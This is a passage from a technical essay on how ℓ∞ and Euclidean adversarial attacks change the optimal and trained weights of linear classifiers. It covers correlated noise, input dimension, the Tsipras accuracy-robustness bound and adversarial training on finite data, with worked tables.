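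When every feature has the same noise, the equal-noise theorem applies, and a larger budget can only make the weights less equal. ℓ∞ robustness can therefore spread the weight, measured in standardized units, only if the attacker can move low-noise features further relative to their noise than noisy ones. More generally, if feature i has its own budget ε_i, the best weight for it is its shift μ_i, thresholded at ε_i and divided by σ_i². If each ε_i is proportional to σ_i, the features with the lowest |μ_i|/σ_i drop out first, so in this case an attack does remove the noisy features.

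Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) note in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* that squeezing the data along one direction should make a classifier less robust to perturbations in that direction. Mutual information, a standard measure of how much information a feature carries about the label, does not change under such rescaling, so they add a penalty that depends on the scale of the inputs.

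I think the natural scale is usually the one that describes what the attacker can do. For images, it is reasonable to assume the same limit on the change in brightness for every pixel. For a table of ages, incomes and blood pressures, a single ε has no obvious meaning until someone chooses the units.

### Shared noise limits the gain from averaging

So far the noise has been independent across features, but real features often share errors. For example, a change in lighting affects many pixels of a photograph at once.

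Suppose k features have the same shift and the same noise σ, and every pair of noise terms has correlation ρ. We can think of each feature's noise as a shared part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the separate part by k, so the average has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Relative to a single feature, the noise falls by a factor of 1/√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). This factor is √k if the noise is independent (ρ = 0), so it grows without limit as k increases, but it cannot exceed 1/√ρ if the noise is correlated (ρ > 0). For k = 100, a correlation of ρ = 0.1 reduces the factor from 10 to about 3.

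The next table applies this to the earlier hundred noisy features, with shifts of 1, noise of 2 and ε = 0.4. Equal weights are still best because the features are interchangeable.

| Correlation ρ | Noise reduction, 100 features | Robust error, 100 features | Robust error, unlimited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.13% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 1.7% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 33.6% | 33.6% |

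A weak correlation of 0.1 raises the robust error from 0.13% to 18.2%, and adding more features of the same kind barely helps. N_eff is 100 in every row of the 100-feature column. It measures how evenly the classifier distributes its weight. We can use it to infer how much noise the classifier averages out only if the noise is independent.

### The general problem

With correlated noise and unequal shifts, we can no longer find the best weights one feature at a time. The general solution uses the covariance matrix Σ, which has the noise variances σ_i² on its diagonal and the covariances between features elsewhere. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, state it as a problem about moving the class averages. Among all vectors z with every |z_i| ≤ ε, find the one that minimizes

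(μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z).

The square root of this quantity is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the remaining shift μ − z relative to the noise in its direction. The attacker moves the average of the positive class by −z and that of the negative class by +z, which makes the two classes as hard to tell apart as the budget allows. The best robust weights are then

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z),

and the smallest robust error is Φ(−D), where D is the minimum Mahalanobis distance. These are also the ordinary best weights for data whose shifts are μ − z.

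If the noise is independent across features, Σ is diagonal and the problem splits into one problem per feature. The best z_i is the point closest to μ_i within the budget, so t_i is the remainder μ_i − z_i. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then divides t_i by σ_i².

Dan and colleagues call 2D the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. The ordinary ratio uses μ in place of μ − z, and their example shows that it does not determine the best robust error. One data set has a single feature with a shift of 6, and another has d features, each with a shift of 6/√d. Every feature has noise of 1, so both data sets have the same ordinary ratio and the same tiny error on unperturbed inputs. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.06, the best robust error is still tiny for the first data set but 50% for the second.

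The theorem is credited to Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019). *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* proves that linear classifiers are optimal, and the proof also holds for correlated noise. The result covers every attack whose set of allowed perturbations is convex and symmetric around zero, so the same calculation works for Euclidean budgets and for budgets that differ between features.

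### A feature with no shift can still be useful

The rule that a robust classifier should ignore every feature whose shift is below ε also fails when noise is correlated. Suppose one feature has a shift of 1 and a second has a shift of 0, and both have noise of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. On its own, the second feature contains no information about the label, but the classifier can use it to subtract most of the noise from the first.

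Without an attack, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.9) and reduce the error from 15.9% for the first feature alone to 1.1%. Under attack, subtracting the second feature also lets the attacker shift the classifier's score further, because the attacker can move that feature too. The general formula gives the following results.

| Budget ε | Second weight divided by first | Robust error, best weights | Robust error, first feature only |
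|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 1.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | −0.84 | 7.5% | 21.2% |
| 0.4 | −0.58 | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30.9% | 30.9% |

At ε = 0.2, for example, the attacker can reduce the shifts to 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying these by Σ⁻¹ gives weights proportional to 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.62 and 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.52.

The second feature drops out only at ε = 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, although its shift is below every positive budget. So when features have correlated noise, the size of the shift alone cannot determine which ones a robust classifier should keep. The attack still makes the weights less equal in this example, because canceling shared noise requires extra weight, which increases the effect of the attack.

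### A Euclidean attack acts like extra noise

An ℓ∞ attack reduces the features' shifts but doesn't change their noise, so features with equal shifts keep the same ratio of weights. Suppose two features both have a shift of 1, with independent noise of standard deviations 0.5 and 2. The best weights without an attack are 4 and 0.25, a ratio of 16. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget ε below 1 multiplies both weights by 1 − ε, so the ratio stays at 16 until both weights reach zero at ε = 1.

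A Euclidean attack does change the ratio. Solving the problem of Dan and colleagues with the constraint ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε gives, for independent noise,

w_i = μ_i/(σ_i² + κ),

where κ is the same for every feature and grows with ε. The classifier behaves as if the attack had added noise of variance κ to every feature. This matters most for the features that had little noise before. With κ = 1, which corresponds to a Euclidean budget of about 0.82, the ratio in the example falls from 16 to 4.

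Ilyas and colleagues describe the same effect in a slightly different model. Their classifier fits a Gaussian distribution to each class by choosing the mean μ and covariance Σ that give the data the highest likelihood, and then predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. For the robust version, they fit the same distributions to the worst Euclidean perturbation of each training example. They prove that robust training learns the true mean but replaces the true covariance Σ with

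Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows from zero as the budget increases. The result holds for budgets below some positive limit. It concerns a slightly relaxed version of the training problem, which approaches the exact one exponentially fast as the number of features grows.

When 1/λ = 0.01, the classifier weights the low-noise feature, whose variance is 0.0004, as if its variance were 0.0122, about thirty times the true value. It weights a feature with variance 4 as if its variance were 4.02, an increase of half a percent. The low-noise feature therefore loses most of its advantage, while the weight of the noisy feature hardly changes.

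The training objective is not the robust error, so the formula differs from adding κ. But both formulas raise small variances by a large factor and large variances by a small one, and neither sets any weight to zero.

In the data with one low-noise feature and a hundred noisy ones, minimizing the robust error under either attack spreads the weight across more features than in the standard classifier. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.4 removes the low-noise feature, whereas a Euclidean attack with the same ε only reduces its weight. Under the Euclidean attack, κ is about 0.14 and N_eff is 84, compared with an N_eff of 1.1 for the standard classifier, and the low-noise feature still gets almost six times the weight of each noisy one. The Euclidean attack is weaker at the same ε because the attacker has to divide the 0.4 among all the features.

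As κ grows, the weights approach the shifts μ_i, and the effect of the noise on them vanishes. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result about the gradient of the classifier, which for a linear score is the weight vector. In the worst case over possible shifts, robust training brings the gradient closer to the direction that connects the two class averages. They use this to explain why the gradients of robustly trained image classifiers tend to look more meaningful to people.

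Ilyas et al. and Bhagoji et al. attribute the conflict between accuracy and robustness in these models to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The noise makes some changes to an input more common than others, but the attack budget limits changes on a scale chosen without regard to the noise. Bhagoji et al. show that if the budget instead limits the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the noise, the conflict disappears and the standard weights Σ⁻¹μ are best at every budget size.

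## How the number of features changes the answer

Adding features to a linear classifier lets it average out more independent noise, but it also gives an attacker more features to perturb slightly. Which effect is larger depends on how the shifts of the added features compare with ε. The best-known argument about dimension leaves out these shifts, and people have disagreed ever since about what it proves.

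### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a linear classifier is easy to attack if it has enough features. Suppose a classifier has n weights, all +1 or −1, and an attacker changes every feature by 0.01. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by 0.01n. If the changes have random, independent signs, most of them cancel. Their variances add up, so the total change has a standard deviation of √(n × 0.01²) = 0.01√n.

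| Number of features n | Aligned changes | Random changes, typical size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

Goodfellow and colleagues call this a sort of "accidental steganography". The classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even if other patterns in the input are much stronger. They conclude that training on random noise is an inefficient defense, because on average the noise doesn't change the score.

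With unequal weights the ratio is √N_eff, as before, so features with little or no weight hardly count. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove a version of this in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*. Starting from an input, they compare the amount of random noise needed to change a classifier's answer with some small probability to the size of the smallest worst-case perturbation that changes it. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the two differ by a factor of √N_eff, up to constants that depend only on the chosen probability.

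A classifier that uses a single feature therefore has no such gap, however many features the input has. If the weights point in a random direction, the factor is about 0.8√d, so N_eff is about 0.64d. For Euclidean perturbations, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* gives a factor of order √d for every linear classifier, whatever its weights.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar contrast for linear regression with Gaussian features. As the dimension grows, the performance lost by making the model robust to all but a small share of random perturbations goes to zero, but the loss from making it robust to the worst perturbation does not.

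### What to compare the attack with

We can't tell whether a change of 100 in the score is large until we know how large the score usually is. Suppose a classifier puts equal weights on d features, each with shift μ and independent noise σ. The table shows this same classifier with its weights at three different scales.

| Size of each weight | Mean margin | Noise in the score | Fall under attack |
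|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dμ | √d σ | dε |
| 1/√d | √d μ | σ | √d ε |
| 1/d | μ | σ/√d | ε |

The effect of an attack grows in proportion to d, to √d or not at all, depending on the scale of the weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue for √d as a correction to Goodfellow and colleagues. Engineers usually start a neural network with weights of typical size 1/√d, so that the size of a neuron's output doesn't depend on its number of inputs. But the attack's effect would stay constant only if the weights shrank as 1/d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the effect grows as √d in untrained networks of most common designs. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training, but weakened and eventually disappeared with stronger regularization, here a penalty on large gradients.

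Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of features. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio of the attack's effect to the score stays constant. In the table, that ratio is ε/μ on every scale.

They tested this on MNIST images of 3s and 7s, using the original 28 × 28 pixel images and copies enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation. They added a little random noise at both sizes. A linear support vector machine, which is trained to separate the classes with a wide margin, had an error rate of 2.7% at either size. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes, although the large images have fifty times as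 many pixels.

Both comparisons are correct, and the robust error combines them. Relative to the noise, the attack grows as √d, but so does the mean margin, and what remains is

√d(μ − ε)/σ.

As in the splitting test, dimension only amplifies an advantage that the defender or the attacker already has on each single feature.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that neural networks show the opposite of the MNIST result. Across several designs, including some built to be robust, the smallest perturbation needed for a given success rate fell steadily as image resolution rose. The two findings need not conflict, because interpolation adds pixels but no new detail, while a network trained on sharper images may learn to use fine detail with small shifts.

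It is also unclear how far the linear argument explains attacks on deep networks. The argument assumes a single linear region, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line from an image to its attacked version crossed many. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that a linear approximation predicted most of the damage. A linear classifier needs no approximation, so the only uncertainty is about the shifts.

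### How many small shifts replace one large one

Suppose one feature has shift M and k others have a smaller shift m, all with independent noise σ. Used alone, the large-shift feature gives a robust error of Φ(−(M − ε)/σ). The k small-shift features, used alone with equal weights, give Φ(−√k(m − ε)/σ). As long as m is above ε, the small shifts do better when

k > ((M − ε)/(m − ε))².

The table gives the break-even number for M = 1 and m = 0.2. The last column gives the break-even number when the noise terms of the small-shift features have a correlation of 0.01.

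| Budget ε | Break-even k, independent noise | Break-even k, correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 81 | about 422 |
| 0.15 | 289 | no number suffices |
| 0.19 | 6,561 | no number suffices |
| 0.2 | no number suffices | no number suffices |

The attack weakens the small shifts more, so it takes more of them to compensate. A hundred small-shift features at least match the large one up to a budget of ε = 0.11, ten thousand up to 0.192, and a million up to 0.199. Going from ten thousand features to a million therefore raises this limit by less than 0.01.

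Lower noise helps in a similar way. If the small-shift features had half the noise of the large-shift feature, a quarter as many would be enough, but the limit would still be ε = 0.2. Correlation does more harm because it restricts how much averaging can reduce the noise. With a correlation of 0.01, averaging can reduce it by a factor of ten at most, but at ε = 0.15 the small-shift features would need a factor of 17.

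The break-even number comes from comparing two groups of features used separately, but the best classifier combines them whenever m is above ε. With 81 small-shift features at ε = 0.1, a classifier that uses either group alone has a robust error of 18.4%. Using both groups with the best weights reduces it to 10.2%.

### Features that all keep the same shift

Spreading weight across features works best when every new feature has the same shift μ > ε and independent noise. The attack then only increases the number of features the classifier needs to reach a given error, by a factor of (μ/(μ − ε))².

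With μ = 0.2 and σ = 1, a standard error of 1% takes 136 features. A robust error of 1% takes 542 features at ε = 0.1, 2,165 at ε = 0.15 and about 54,000 at ε = 0.19.

Tanay and Griffin constructed an image problem of this kind to show that linear classifiers in high dimensions don't always have adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left half and nearly equal weights on all 5,000 pixels of the right half.

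Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so each pixel on the right has a shift of 0.5. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half gray, which would make the image ambiguous to people too. The effects of the 5,000 pixel changes add up, but each change still has to be as large as it would be in an image with a single pixel.

### Shifts that shrink as features are added

Now suppose that each shift is 3/√d, with σ = 1. A classifier with equal weights has a mean margin three standard deviations above zero at every d, so its standard error is the same at every d. But the largest attack it can withstand shrinks as d grows.

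| Number of features d | Shift 3/√d | Standard error | Robust error at ε = 0.1 | Budget that reverses the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.35% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.6 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 0.3 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 0.13% | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3,600 | 0.05 | 0.13% | 99.87% | 0.1 |

The standard error alone gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Goodfellow's conclusion fits this case because, when the shift per feature is small enough, a tiny perturbation can overturn an accurate classifier's predictions.

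The model of Tsipras and colleagues has d features of this kind, each with a shift η of order 1/√d, and one feature x₁ that an attacker cannot easily flip. The feature x₁ equals the label y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise.

With d = 900 and η = 0.1, averaging the small-shift features gives 99.87% accuracy, which an attack with ε = 0.2 lowers to 0.13%.

The failure is not specific to averaging. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, linear or not, has a robust accuracy of at most

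pδ/(1 − p)

when ε is at least 2η. Their proof uses an attacker who leaves x₁ alone and moves every other feature by 2η against the label. Those features then have exactly the distribution that they normally have in the other class.

1. Let A be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs where x₁ agrees with the label, and B its error rate where x₁ disagrees. The standard error is pA + (1 − p)B.
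2. An attacked input where x₁ agrees with the label looks just like an ordinary input from the other class where x₁ disagrees. The classifier is right about the attacked input exactly when it would be wrong about the ordinary one, which happens at rate B.
3. In the same way, the classifier is right at rate A about attacked inputs where x₁ disagrees with the label. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore pB + (1 − p)A.
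4. The standard error is at most δ. Because p is at least one half, the accuracy under attack is highest if all the permitted errors go into B, which makes B = δ/(1 − p) and gives the bound.

For p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones, and one that is right on 96% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 76% of attacked ones. At 95%, the bound no longer forces a loss, and a classifier that uses only x₁ is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 95% of attacked ones. Classifiers can also nearly reach the bound at accuracies in between. With d = 900, for example, a classifier that follows x₁ on a random fifth of the inputs and the average on the rest is right on 98.9% of ordinary inputs and 19.1% of attacked ones.

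The conflict comes from the distribution, so unlimited training data would not remove it. The bound does not contain d. The number of features matters only because a large d makes the average accurate even when η is very small, and a very small attack is then sufficient. For η = 3/√d, the required budget of 2η falls from 0.2 at d = 900 to 0.006 at d = 1,000,000, while x₁ is still +1 or −1.

Half of that budget, ε = η, already makes the small-shift features useless. The attacker can move their means to zero, so they contain no information about the label and no classifier can have robust accuracy above p. The soft-thresholding rule also drops these features at ε = η. With the full budget of 2η, the attacker can turn them into evidence for the wrong class.

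Tsipras and colleagues also work out the weights that training would produce for a support vector machine whose weight vector has Euclidean length 1. The training loss is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises linearly below that. They assume that η is at least 4/√d and that p is at most 0.975.

By symmetry, the small-shift features all get the same weight, so we can treat them as one combined feature z, their sum divided by √d. For η = 4/√d, z has mean 4y and standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only z has an average loss below 0.0004. If z had a weight below 1/√2, the errors of x₁ alone would add more than that to the average loss, so standard training gives z at least this weight. The resulting classifier has standard accuracy above 99%, and robust accuracy below 1% when ε is at least 2η.

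Adversarial training with the same budget gives every small-shift feature zero weight. The classifier then uses only x₁, and its accuracy is p with or without an attack, for every ε below 1. With d = 900, N_eff is at least 480 after standard training and exactly 1 after adversarial training. So in the best-known model of many weak features, ℓ∞ robustness concentrates the weight as much as possible.

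### Shifts that get smaller down the list

In many problems, a few features are strong and many others are progressively weaker. Suppose the shift of feature i is 1/√i, with σ = 1, so that the shifts are 1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on. Feature 100 has a shift of exactly 0.1, so at ε = 0.1 the best robust classifier uses only the first 99 features, whether there are a hundred in total or a million.

| Number of features d | Standard error, standard weights | Robust error at ε = 0.1, standard weights | Robust error at ε = 0.1, best weights |
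|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 31.7% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 99.9% | 5.8% |

Without an attack, the long tail of features improves accuracy. The squared shifts add up to about ln d + 0.58, which grows without limit, so the standard error keeps falling slowly as d increases. Under attack, the tail only increases the error, and at d = 10,000 the standard classifier, with an N_eff of about 4,000, is almost always wrong.

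The robust classifier uses 99 features at every d from 100 upwards, so adding more features of this kind does not change it. Its N_eff is about 30 because the 99 weights are very unequal. The budget ε determines how many features it uses, roughly 1/ε², so halving ε to 0.05 would raise the number from 99 to 399.

### Signal-to-noise conditions

Some researchers have looked for a single number that tells whether a robust linear classifier can exist. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, use the signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖₂/σ. The mean margin w·μ is at most ‖w‖₂‖μ‖₂, so the robust error of a linear classifier in the equal-noise model is at least

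Φ(−(‖μ‖₂/σ − √N_eff · ε/σ)).

Without an attack, a ratio of about 3 is enough for a good classifier. Under attack, the ratio has to exceed √N_eff · ε/σ by a similar amount.

To turn this into a condition on the data, Shi and Ding tie the attack budget ε to the noise. They reason that a perturbation smaller than the ordinary noise is hard to notice, and that a useful defense must withstand at least that much. The largest of d independent noise values grows in proportion to σ√(log d), so they let ε grow at the same rate. Since N_eff is at least 1, the signal-to-noise ratio must be at least of order √(log d). Euclidean attacks require a ratio of order √d, and they conclude that ℓ∞ robustness is the easiest kind to achieve.

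The √(log d) condition is necessary for robustness, but a data set can satisfy it easily and still have no robust classifier. The condition corresponds to N_eff = 1, the value for a classifier that uses a single feature. With equal weights on all d features, the same inequality requires a ratio of order √(d log d), which is more than a Euclidean attack requires.

The next table applies the condition to the three patterns of shifts, with σ = 1. The growing budget is 0.3√(2 ln d), or 30% of the usual approximation for the largest noise value.

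| Shifts | Signal-to-noise ratio | Best robust error, ε fixed at 0.1 | Best robust error, growing ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every feature | √d | falls towards 0% | 50% from d = 259 |
| 3/√d for every feature | 3 | 50% from d = 900 | 50% from d = 18 |
| 1/√i for feature i | about √(ln d) | 5.8% from d = 100 | 50% from d = 259 |

When every shift is 1, the signal-to-noise ratio at d = 259 is 16, far above √(ln d), which is 2.4. By then the growing budget has passed 1, so the attacker can cancel every shift. With shifts of 1/√i, the ratio grows at exactly the rate the condition requires, and robustness fails at the same point. With shifts of 3/√d, the condition correctly excludes robustness for large d, but it is based on a much larger budget than the attacker needs. At d = 900 that budget is 1.1, while 0.1 is enough to make the small shifts useless.

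Whether the budget should grow with d depends on how it is justified. Goodfellow and colleagues based theirs on the precision of each pixel, which doesn't change when the image has more pixels. With a fixed budget, the table shows three different outcomes, and the signal-to-noise ratio alone isn't enough to predict them.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a condition in the other direction, in a lemma on the best robust linear classifier that assumes ε√d is less than ‖μ‖₂. If all d shifts were at most ε, ‖μ‖₂ would be at most ε√d, so the inequality guarantees that at least one shift is above ε. Some linear classifier then has a robust error below 50% under an ℓ∞ attack. But the inequality is far from necessary. With shifts of 1/√i, d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the best robust error is 5.8%, even though ε√d is 10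 and ‖μ‖₂ is only 3.1.

When all features have equal noise, the exact condition is that ‖t‖₂/σ is large, where t is the vector of soft-thresholded shifts. This ratio is half the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio of Dan and colleagues.

Shi and Ding instead conclude from the high requirements that the usual definition of an adversarial example is too broad. They propose a separate limit on how far an attack may move an input along the line between the two class averages, because a large move in that direction really changes the class. For the 900 features with shifts of 0.1, the class averages are 6 apart in Euclidean distance, and an attack with ε = 0.2 moves every input by exactly 6 along that line. If the limit were 1, the standard classifier's error would be at most Φ(−2), or 2.3%, whatever the attacker did in other directions.

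But a real attacker has no reason to respect such a limit. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack also leaves x₁ unchanged, so a person who judged the input by x₁ would still assign it to the same class.

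## What training on finite data produces

A training procedure has to choose the weights from n labeled examples, without access to the true mean shifts. The weights then depend not only on the attack but also on the exact form of the training objective, including any limit on the size of w, and on the error in the estimated shifts. This error can leave weight on thousands of features that contain no information about the label.

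### The ℓ1 norm inside the loss

Training minimizes the average of a loss that falls as the margin grows. For a margin m, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)) and the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − m). The worst perturbation lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimizes the average over the training examples of

ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)) or max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖₁).

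Dobriban and colleagues point out that both averages are convex functions of w, so a computer can minimize them efficiently. The share of misclassified examples jumps as w changes and has no such guarantee.

An ordinary ℓ1 penalty adds λ‖w‖₁ outside the loss, to the average of ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)), where λ sets the penalty's strength. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the penalty inside the loss, unlike this one, can fade once the classifier is confident.

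The penalty that adversarial training places on ‖w‖₁ shrinks as an example's margin under attack grows. With the logistic loss, a small increase in ‖w‖₁ raises the loss on an attacked example at a rate of εp, where p is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 at a margin of 0 under attack, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. With the hinge loss, the rate is ε for examples whose margin under attack is below 1 and zero for the rest. An ordinary penalty of λ‖w‖₁ increases the loss at a rate of λ whatever the margin.

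It would be natural to conclude that adversarial training stops excluding features once the classifier is confident. But the examples also exert less influence on the weights as p falls, and in the same proportion. Setting the derivative of the adversarial logistic loss to zero shows what remains:

1. For each feature, take the average of yx_i over the training examples, weighting each example by its p. Hard examples therefore count most.
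2. If the feature has a nonzero weight, this average equals ε in size.
3. If the feature has zero weight, the average is at most ε in size.

The ordinary penalty leads to the same conditions with two changes. The probabilities come from unattacked margins, and the threshold is λ/q instead of ε, where q is the average probability given to the wrong label. When all weights are zero, q is 0.5 and the threshold is 2λ. If q is 5% for the finished classifier, the threshold is 20λ. With λ = 0.005, the threshold starts at 0.01 and ends at 0.1.

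In the Gaussian model with equal noise and unlimited data, the weighted average for feature i is μ_i − kw_i, where k is the same positive number for every feature. Both objectives therefore soft-threshold the shifts and differ only in the threshold. The attack fixes the threshold at ε, while an ordinary penalty's threshold rises as the classifier fits better.

The two penalties agree exactly when the attacker has a single budget for the whole training set. This is the attacker in a result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, which Schmidt and colleagues cite as proof that robustness to a specific set of perturbations is equivalent to the standard support vector machine. Suppose the ℓ∞ norms of the perturbations sum to at most c. A perturbation of size b raises an example's hinge loss by at most b‖w‖₁, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖₁. The attacker can reach this maximum by using the whole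 budget on one example that is already misclassified.

If no linear classifier separates the training data, such an example exists for every w, and the worst-case loss is the ordinary hinge loss plus c‖w‖₁, with the penalty outside the hinge. On separable data the equivalence can fail, because the attacker may have to use part of the budget before any hinge loss rises above zero. With a Euclidean budget, the same argument gives c‖w‖₂. Adversarial training instead gives every example its own budget of ε, so an attacker cannot move the unused budget of a confidently classified example to another one.

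### Limits on the weights

Theoretical papers often replace these losses with the linear loss, which is simply minus the margin. Let μ̂_i be the estimated shift of feature i, that is, the average of yx_i over the training examples. The average margin under attack is then

w·μ̂ − ε‖w‖₁,

which is at most the sum of |w_i|(|μ̂_i| − ε) over all features. Doubling w doubles this quantity, so the problem has no solution until someone limits the size of w. The choice of limit largely determines whether the weights come out even.

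- A limit on ‖w‖₂ gives weights proportional to the soft-thresholded estimates.
- A limit on ‖w‖₁ puts all the weight on the feature with the largest estimate.
- A limit on the largest weight gives every feature with an estimate above ε the same weight, the maximum allowed.

Take four features with estimated shifts of 1, 0.6, 0.52 and 0.3. The table scales the weights so that the largest is 1.

| Limit on | Weights at ε = 0 | N_eff | Weights at ε = 0.5 | N_eff |
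|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₂ | 1, 0.6, 0.52, 0.3 | 3.4 | 1, 0.2, 0.04, 0 | 1.5 |
| ‖w‖₁ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 |

A limit on the largest weight produces equal weights with or without an attack, and the attack only removes features. Someone who looks only at the last row at ε = 0.5 could easily attribute the equal weights to robustness, and I think this is one reason people think robust weights are even.

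Equal weights are also a poor choice for these data. If the estimates are correct and each feature has independent noise of 0.2, the robust error at ε = 0.5 is 0.54% for the first row and 0.62% for the single feature. With three equal weights it is 3.7%, because the attack removes most of the shift from the features with shifts of 0.6 and 0.52, but each still adds as much noise as the best feature.

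Limiting the p-norm of w for different values of p above 1 gives a continuous range between these cases. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute weights. Under this limit, each weight is proportional to its soft-thresholded estimate raised to the power 1/(p − 1). In the example at ε = 0.5, p = 3 gives weights of 1, 0.45, 0.2 and 0, and an N_eff of 2.2.

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) gives conditions under which the attack leaves the best weights unchanged for each limit, without a Gaussian assumption. For a limit on ‖w‖₁, it is enough that the largest shift is at least ε. For a limit on ‖w‖ₚ with 1 < p < ∞, all nonzero shifts must have the same size, which must be at least ε. With enough data, the same conditions determine whether standard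 and adversarial training produce the same weights.

They also criticize earlier work by Chen and colleagues for considering only a limit on the largest weight. Under that limit, standard and robust weights agree whenever every nonzero shift exceeds ε, however unequal the shifts are. This makes the conflict between accuracy and robustness look rarer than it is under a Euclidean limit.

### Useless features that survive training

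Dobriban and colleagues prove that, with a limit on ‖w‖₂, the trained weights are exactly the soft-thresholded estimates, scaled to the allowed length. This is the population solution with μ̂ in place of μ. The formula holds for any data, but how good the weights are depends on how close μ̂ is to μ.

In the Gaussian model, each estimate has a standard deviation of σ/√n around the true shift. A feature with no shift at all will therefore sometimes have an estimate larger than ε and get a nonzero weight. Among d such useless features, the expected number that survive is

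2d · Φ(−ε√n/σ).

Suppose we train a classifier on 100 examples with one useful feature, whose shift is 1, and 10,000 useless features. The next table shows typical results when the training budget equals the attacker's budget. The last column gives the robust error of the best weights, which use only the useful feature.

| Budget ε | Noise σ | Useless features kept | N_eff | Standard error | Robust error | Lowest robust error |
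|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 6,300 | 46% | 46% | 15.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3,173 | 1,770 | 41% | above 99.9% | 18.4% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 27 | 4 | 17% | 36% | 24.2% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1,336 | 740 | 47% | above 99.9% | 36.3% |

At ε = 0.1, the trained classifier spreads its weight over thousands of features, for reasons unrelated to averaging out noise. Each nonzero weight is small, but together they add up to about 167, compared with 0.9 for the useful feature, and an attacker can exploit all of them. At ε = 0.3, doubling the noise has a similar effect, raising the number of features with nonzero weight from 27 to 1,336.

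So noise and dimension can spread the weight across useless features, even though the best weights in every row have an N_eff of 1. Adversarial training gets closer to 1 than standard training, which keeps all 10,000 useless features, but with so few examples it may still end far above 1. Someone who saw only an N_eff of 1,770 after adversarial training might wrongly conclude that robustness favors many weak features.

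More data removes these features quickly. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, about 1,500 examples reduce the expected number that remain to one. The number of examples needed is proportional to σ²/ε², so doubling σ requires four times as many. This number grows only slowly with the number of features, and a million useless features would require about 2,400 examples.

Training with a larger ε also helps. With 100 examples and σ = 1, training at ε = 0.39 leaves the classifier with about one useless feature on average. Its robust error against an attack of size 0.1 is about 18.5%, close to the minimum of 18.4%. This works only because the useful feature has a shift far above 0.39. If the useful features had shifts around 0.2, a threshold high enough to remove the noise would remove them as well.

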